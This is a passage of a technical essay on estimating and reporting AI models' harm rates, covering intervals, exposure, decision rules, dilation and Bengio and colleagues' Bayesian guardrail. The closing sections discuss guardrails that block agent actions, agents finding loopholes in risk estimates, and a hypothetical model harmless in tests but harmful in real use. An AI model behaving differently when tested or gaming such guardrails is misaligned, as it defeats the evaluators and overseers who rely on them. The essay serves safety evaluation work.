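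| Line | Full version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Prompt A: judge J flagged 3 of 100 answers. Prompt B: 0 of 100 | "Model M is harmful in 1.5% of cases (± 0.9%)" |
| Conditions | Version of 3 November 2026; temperature 1.0; no system prompt, tools or filters; runs spread over 9 to 13 November | Missing |
| Unit | One answer to one prompt in a fresh session | "Cases" |
| Counts | A: 3 flagged, 97 passed. B: 0 flagged, 100 passed. No unsettled outputs or broken runs | Missing |
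| Judge | Model J with published instructions; against human labels it flagged 45 of 50 harmful outputs and passed 196 of 200 harmless ones | Missing |
| Sampling error | Two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the flagged rate. A: 0.6% to 8.5%. B: 0% to 3.6% | "± 0.9%", of no stated kind |
| Judge error | A: corrected rate 1.1%; 0% to 3.0% from the judge's error alone. B: 0% | Missing |
| Sampling and judge error together | A: 0% to 7.9%. B: 0% to 4.0% if the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, or to 4.5% if it catches 80% | Missing |
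| Other conditions | With the safety-researcher system prompt, A: 12 of 100 flagged (6.4% to 20.0%). B: 0 of 100 (0% to 3.6%) | Missing |
| Priors or sets | Imprecise beta model with $s=1$, expected flagged rate. A: 3.0% to 4.0%. B: 0% to 1.0% | Missing |
| Usage profile | None; the rates describe two prompts and not average use | Missing |
| Stopping rule | 100 runs per prompt and condition, a number chosen before the first run | Missing |
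| Not tested | Other wordings and languages, longer conversations, tools, and the judge's error rates under the second system prompt | Missing |

The arithmetic in the bad version is correct. Pooling the prompts gives 3 harmful outputs in 200 runs, and the standard error is 0.9 points if all 200 runs have the same harm rate. But a reader who takes the ± for a 95% interval will conclude that the rate lies between 0.6% and 2.4%. Prompt A's flagged rate is above that range, and its rate under the second system prompt is five times the upper end. The word "cases" also suggests that the figure describes ordinary use.

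For Prompt B, the judge's misses appear on the line after the one for judge error because they matter only in combination with the limited number of runs. If the judge catches any share of harmful outputs but would never flag one however many runs the evaluator made, the true rate must be zero.

Merging the lines for prompt A into one range from 0% to 20% would be a mistake, because a customer who knows which system prompt applies to them needs only the rate for that system prompt. A single interval can cover both sampling error and judge error, because both affect the estimate of the same rate under the same conditions.

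For a test with many prompts, the evaluator should also report the number of prompts, the number of prompt families, the number of runs per prompt, and the weights used in any average. In the line for sampling error, the evaluator should state whether the interval covers only the listed prompts or the population they came from. These additions would make Anthropic's ± figures much easier to use.

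Thirteen lines per rate would be too much for a system card with hundreds of rates. Most of the lines are the same throughout a test, so the company can print those once and give only the counts and intervals for each rate. It can also publish a file with one row per run, containing the prompt's number and family, the conditions, the time and the verdict. Other people could then compute whichever interval they prefer, check for drift and regroup the results. The prompts can stay private, which keeps developers from training on them and attackers from getting a list of requests that work.

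## From a harm rate to exposure and a decision

A harm rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable if a company runs a prompt ten times but unacceptable if it runs the prompt a million times. Before a release, the company has to estimate the expected harm over the planned use and weigh it against the value of the release.

### Harm over many runs

If a prompt has harm rate $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in $N$ runs and the expected number of harmful outputs are

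$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^N,\qquad E[\text{number}]=Np$$

Both rise with $p$, so the two ends of an interval for the rate give the two ends of an interval for exposure. For 100 further runs of each prompt, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval and the imprecise beta model with $s=1$ give:

| Prompt | Chance of harm, Clopper-Pearson | Chance of harm, imprecise beta | Expected number, Clopper-Pearson | Expected number, imprecise beta |
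|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 in 100) | 46% to 99.99% | 88% to 94% | 0.6 to 8.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| B (0 in 100) | 0% to 97.5% | 0% to 50% | 0 to 3.6 | 0 to 1.0 |

The upper figures for prompt B, 97.5% and 50%, come from the same 100 harmless runs. The 97.5% is the chance of harm if the true rate is 3.6%, the top of the interval. The 50% is the chance of harm averaged over the whole posterior from the most pessimistic prior in the set, so no other prior in the set gives a higher chance. It is lower than 97.5% because that posterior puts most of its weight on rates far below 3.6% and only 2.5% on rates above it.

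The formula $1-(1-p)^{100}$ has to be applied to each possible rate $p$ before averaging over the posterior. The most pessimistic posterior for prompt B has a mean rate of 0.99%, and putting that mean into the formula gives 63% instead of the correct 50%. The expected number of harmful outputs depends only on the mean rate, so using the mean there gives the exact answer.

The choice between the two approaches also determines how many test runs are needed. Suppose a company wants the chance of any harm over the planned use to be at most 5%. It needs about 58 harmless test runs for every planned run with a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit, and 19 with the imprecise beta model.

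Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include this kind of exposure by defining reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure. They average this probability over each posterior and report the lowest and highest averages across their priors. They assume that each task is drawn independently from the usage profile, and they exclude agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

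### When the runs are not alike

Real use can break that assumption without changing the average harm rate. Suppose the average is 1% and the company expects 100 runs, so that it expects one harmful output:

| Source of the harm | Chance of at least one harmful output | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 1% rate, independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| One prompt in ten has a 10% rate and the others 0%; one user picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times | 10% | 10 |
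| On one day in 100 a filter fails and all 100 outputs are harmful | 1% | 100 |

Uneven rates and shared causes make harmful outputs less likely to occur, but more numerous when they do. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one harmful output, but a company that relies on it will be unprepared for a hundred at once. If each of the 100 runs uses a freshly drawn prompt, the uneven rates make no difference, and the chance is again 63%.

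Repeated attempts by one user also increase the number of runs. If 100 users each make a request once and every run has a 1% rate, about one of them gets a harmful answer. If each is willing to try 30 times, about 26 get one. To compute its exposure, a company needs to estimate both how many people will make the request and how many times each is willing to try.

### Four ways to decide with an interval

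Suppose a company wants to run prompt B 1,000 times in a new product. The release is worth $10,000, and each harmful output that reaches a user costs $2,000. For $4,000, the company can add a filter that stops 90% of harmful outputs. It has also promised a customer that no more than 0.1% of the outputs users see will be harmful.

If the expected harm rate is $m$, releasing without the filter earns $10,000 − $2,000,000$m$ on average, and releasing with it earns $6,000 − $200,000$m$. After 100 harmless runs, the imprecise beta model with $s=1$ puts $m$ between 0% and 0.99%.

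| Option | Profit at the lowest expected rate | Profit at the highest expected rate | One-sided 95% limit on harm reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $10,000 | −$9,802 | 3.0% |
| Release with the filter | $6,000 | $4,020 | 0.3% |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The company sets a limit of 0.1% and releases a version only if the upper end of its interval is below that limit. Neither version passes, so the company withholds the product.

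The company can compare the worst cases, using a rule that decision theorists call gamma-maximin. It finds each option's lowest expected profit across the set and picks the option with the highest such figure. Here it picks the filter, whose lowest expected profit is $4,020.

One decision rule keeps every option that is best under at least one member of the set. Decision theorists call such options E-admissible. Releasing without the filter is best if the expected rate is below 1 in 450, or 0.22%, and releasing with the filter is best above that, so both are E-admissible. Withholding is not, because releasing with the filter has a higher payoff at every rate in the range.

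If another 350 sampled runs are also harmless, the highest expected rate falls to 1 in 451. Releasing without the filter is then best under every member of the set, so it is the choice under both gamma-maximin and E-admissibility. Only the filtered version meets the limit, since the unfiltered one would need 2,995 harmless runs.

After the first 100 runs, the limit leads the company to the only option that no member of the set supports. The limit may still be justified, because the profit figures leave out the customer, who bears some of the harm and gets none of the $10,000. But the company should know that the promise costs it at least $4,020 in expected profit.

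The worst-case comparison also depends on which range the company uses. If it took the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6% as the true rate, the filtered version would lose about $1,240, and withholding would be the better choice. The averaged range is the right one for a decision based on expected profit.

E-admissibility often leaves more than one option, so a company needs another criterion to choose between them. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) summarizes the philosopher Isaac Levi's version of E-admissibility, which adds conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values. A cautious company could compare the worst cases of the two remaining options, which again favours the filter.

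A company that doesn't have enough evidence to decide should say what further evidence it needs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, build this into a procedure for approving changes to AI agents. They compare one-sided bounds with a harm ceiling and a minimum success rate, both declared in advance. If the bounds don't support a decision, they list the missing evidence. They tested two gates that refuse an agent's riskier actions and let it try again. The log of 7,200 past episodes wasn't enough to decide on either gate, because it didn't record what the agent does after a refusal. Restarting only the blocked episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

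### What a precise Bayesian would report

A precise Bayesian starts from one prior and chooses the option with the highest expected profit, so she needs no special decision rule. With the Jeffreys prior, her report on prompt B would give an expected harm rate of 0.5%, a 95% credible interval of 0% to 2.5%, and a 29% chance of harm in the next 100 runs. The filtered version would earn $5,010 on average and the unfiltered one $99, so she would choose the filter.

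She can also calculate how much further testing is worth. There is a 47% chance that the next 350 runs are all harmless, in which case she would drop the filter and expect to earn about $2,000 more. The test is therefore worth roughly $950 to her, so she would buy it at $1 a run, or $350 in total.

A company that uses gamma-maximin would not pay $350 for the same test. Under the most pessimistic prior in the set, the test is worth less than $100, because harmful outputs will probably turn up and, even if none do, dropping the filter gains almost nothing. This is a real weakness of judging everything by the worst case, since the company would turn down a test that would raise its profit by $4,000 if the harm rate is really zero.

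The precise Bayesian's weakness is that her decision depends on her prior. A Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior, which assigns about 50% probability to a harm rate below 0.1%, reverses the decision: the unfiltered release earns $8,020 on average and the filtered one $5,802. A careful Bayesian would check several priors and report the reversal, and her report would then look much like one based on a set of priors.

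### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers object to ranges of probability altogether. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, since no acceptable rule connects a range to choices. Let $H$ be the claim that the next 100 runs of prompt B will include a harmful one. With $s=2$, the imprecise beta model gives this a probability between 0% and 75%. An evaluator who cares only about money is told that she will get two offers, one straight after the other:

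- *Bet A:* she loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- *Bet B:* she wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with an exact probability will always take at least one, because bet A is favourable below 60% and bet B above 40%. But the evaluator's range runs from below 40% to above 60%. If she judges each bet on its own, she may reject both and give up a guaranteed $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

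Elga then rejects three obvious fixes. Using the midpoint of her range would make her bet as if she had an exact probability, which defeats the purpose of having a range. She also can't narrow her range until bet B looks good just because she refused bet A, since refusing a bet is no evidence about the model. Finally, she could refuse bet A and commit herself to accepting bet B, but bet B offers her the same money whether or not anyone offered her bet A earlier, so the earlier offer can't change what it is rational to do.

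The best reply is that she should look ahead. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that gamma-maximin escapes his argument if the person foresees her own later choices. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, since together they pay $5 for certain. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and end with nothing, so she takes both.

Other philosophers reject more of Elga's argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, answers Elga by treating an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds an acceptable rule that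 passes Elga's test, but then constructs a more complicated series of choices that is harder for defenders of imprecise probabilities to handle.

Evaluators can publish ranges whichever side is right. Elga says his view allows people to hold different exact probabilities on the same evidence. An evaluator usually writes for many readers, and a range shows what readers with different priors would conclude. The practical lesson of the two bets is that a company using the range should assess connected decisions together, because teams that each apply a worst-case rule to their own part can jointly turn down a guaranteed gain.

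### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make a range of probabilities wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an evaluator has one harmful answer and one harmless answer, and a fair coin decides which of them she gets, unlabelled. The probability that hers is harmful is exactly 50%. She then shows it to an untested judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, with an accuracy $a$ that could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the judge flags the answer, Bayes' rule gives

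$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.5\,a}{0.5\,a+0.5\,(1-a)}=a$$

Her probability now ranges from 0 to 100%. If the judge passes the answer, the probability is $1-a$, which has the same range. She knew before asking that either verdict would widen her estimate from exactly 50% to that full range.

Dilation can make avoiding information look worthwhile. Suppose publishing the answer earns $10 if the answer is harmless and costs $8 if it is harmful. Without a verdict, publishing earns $1 on average. After either verdict, the worst case is a loss of $8, so under gamma-maximin she withholds the answer and earns nothing. If she foresees this, she will pay up to $1 not to hear the verdict. Elga's errata lists such cases as a drawback of the rule and credits the first to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. A precise Bayesian would never pay to avoid free information, because she expects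 to do at least as well with it.

Defenders of ranges can say that the wider range is accurate, because the evaluator knows nothing about the judge and so can't tell what its verdict shows about the answer. The 50% was exact only because of the coin. She can also choose a plan before she sees the verdict. Publishing regardless of the verdict earns $1 on average at every accuracy, and has a better worst case than any plan that depends on the verdict. But she then has to keep to the plan even though it looks bad once she sees the verdict, and Elga denies that a past plan gives anyone a reason to act. In practice, testing the judge first is better. If its accuracy is known to be between 80% and 90%, a flag raises the probability of harm from 50% to between 80% and 90%.

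### Bounding harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

A worst-case rule could also block individual actions while an AI system runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works, updates those probabilities as data arrive, and rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

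They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Write $I^\alpha$ for the theories kept, and $\pi$ for the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta\pi$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every moment:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

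The proof uses the same gambling argument as confidence sequences. The reciprocal of the belief in the true theory never grows on average, so the chance that this belief ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$.

As a small example, take four theories about prompt B, each a possible harm rate with a prior probability of 25%:

| Harm rate | Belief after 100 harmless runs |
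|---|---|
| 0.01% | 43.7% |
| 0.1% | 39.9% |
| 1% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 0.3% |

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the guardrail drops only the 5% theory, so the bound is 1%. The average over all four theories is 0.22%.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. If the true rate is 2% and that rate is not listed, belief will settle on 1%, the listed rate that fits the data best. The guardrail's bound will then be half the true rate, however long it runs.

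Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which the player earns rewards but dies if a reward exceeds a threshold. The guardrail started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. The player died often when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, so this test doesn't show an advantage for the worst-case bound.

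Risk also accumulates over a game, even when the risk of each action is limited. A guardrail that knew the true theory still let the player die often when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of death. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions at that limit would have a 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%, chance of killing the player. To keep the risk over all 25 actions below 10%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.42%.

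The main objection is that the proposal assumes a system that can compute these beliefs and estimate harm, when building one is the hardest part. One of the researchers anticipates this objection in a forum post introducing the work, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and agrees with it. The paper lists further problems, including how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

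*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later design by some of the same researchers, with a different kind of guarantee. Its guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains. The safety result is relative to the beliefs that the data support, not to the truth. The researchers say their theorems don't settle whether those beliefs recognize the relevant hazards. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the wider research programme, doubts that such beliefs could, because observation without action or causal assumptions can't identify what causes what. A commenter replies that some useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before their effects.

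Over-caution is the most important problem for harm rates. Bengio and colleagues note that some theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Suppose the evaluator adds a fifth theory to the four above, with a prior probability of 1%, under which the model is always harmless in tests but harmful in 20% of real runs. After 100 harmless test runs, the theory's probability rises to about 1.8%. The guardrail therefore keeps it, and the bound for real use rises from 1% to 20%. More harmless tests would raise the theory's probability further, because it predicts them perfectly.

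Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. This would help if the theories made different predictions about the mentor, but here they differ on how the model itself behaves in real use. The evaluator could raise $\alpha$ until the fifth theory is excluded, but she would then have no guarantee if that theory is true. To lower the bound without losing the guarantee, she needs harmless runs from real use. These would quickly count against the fifth theory, because if it were true, 20 real runs would all be harmless only about 1% of the time.
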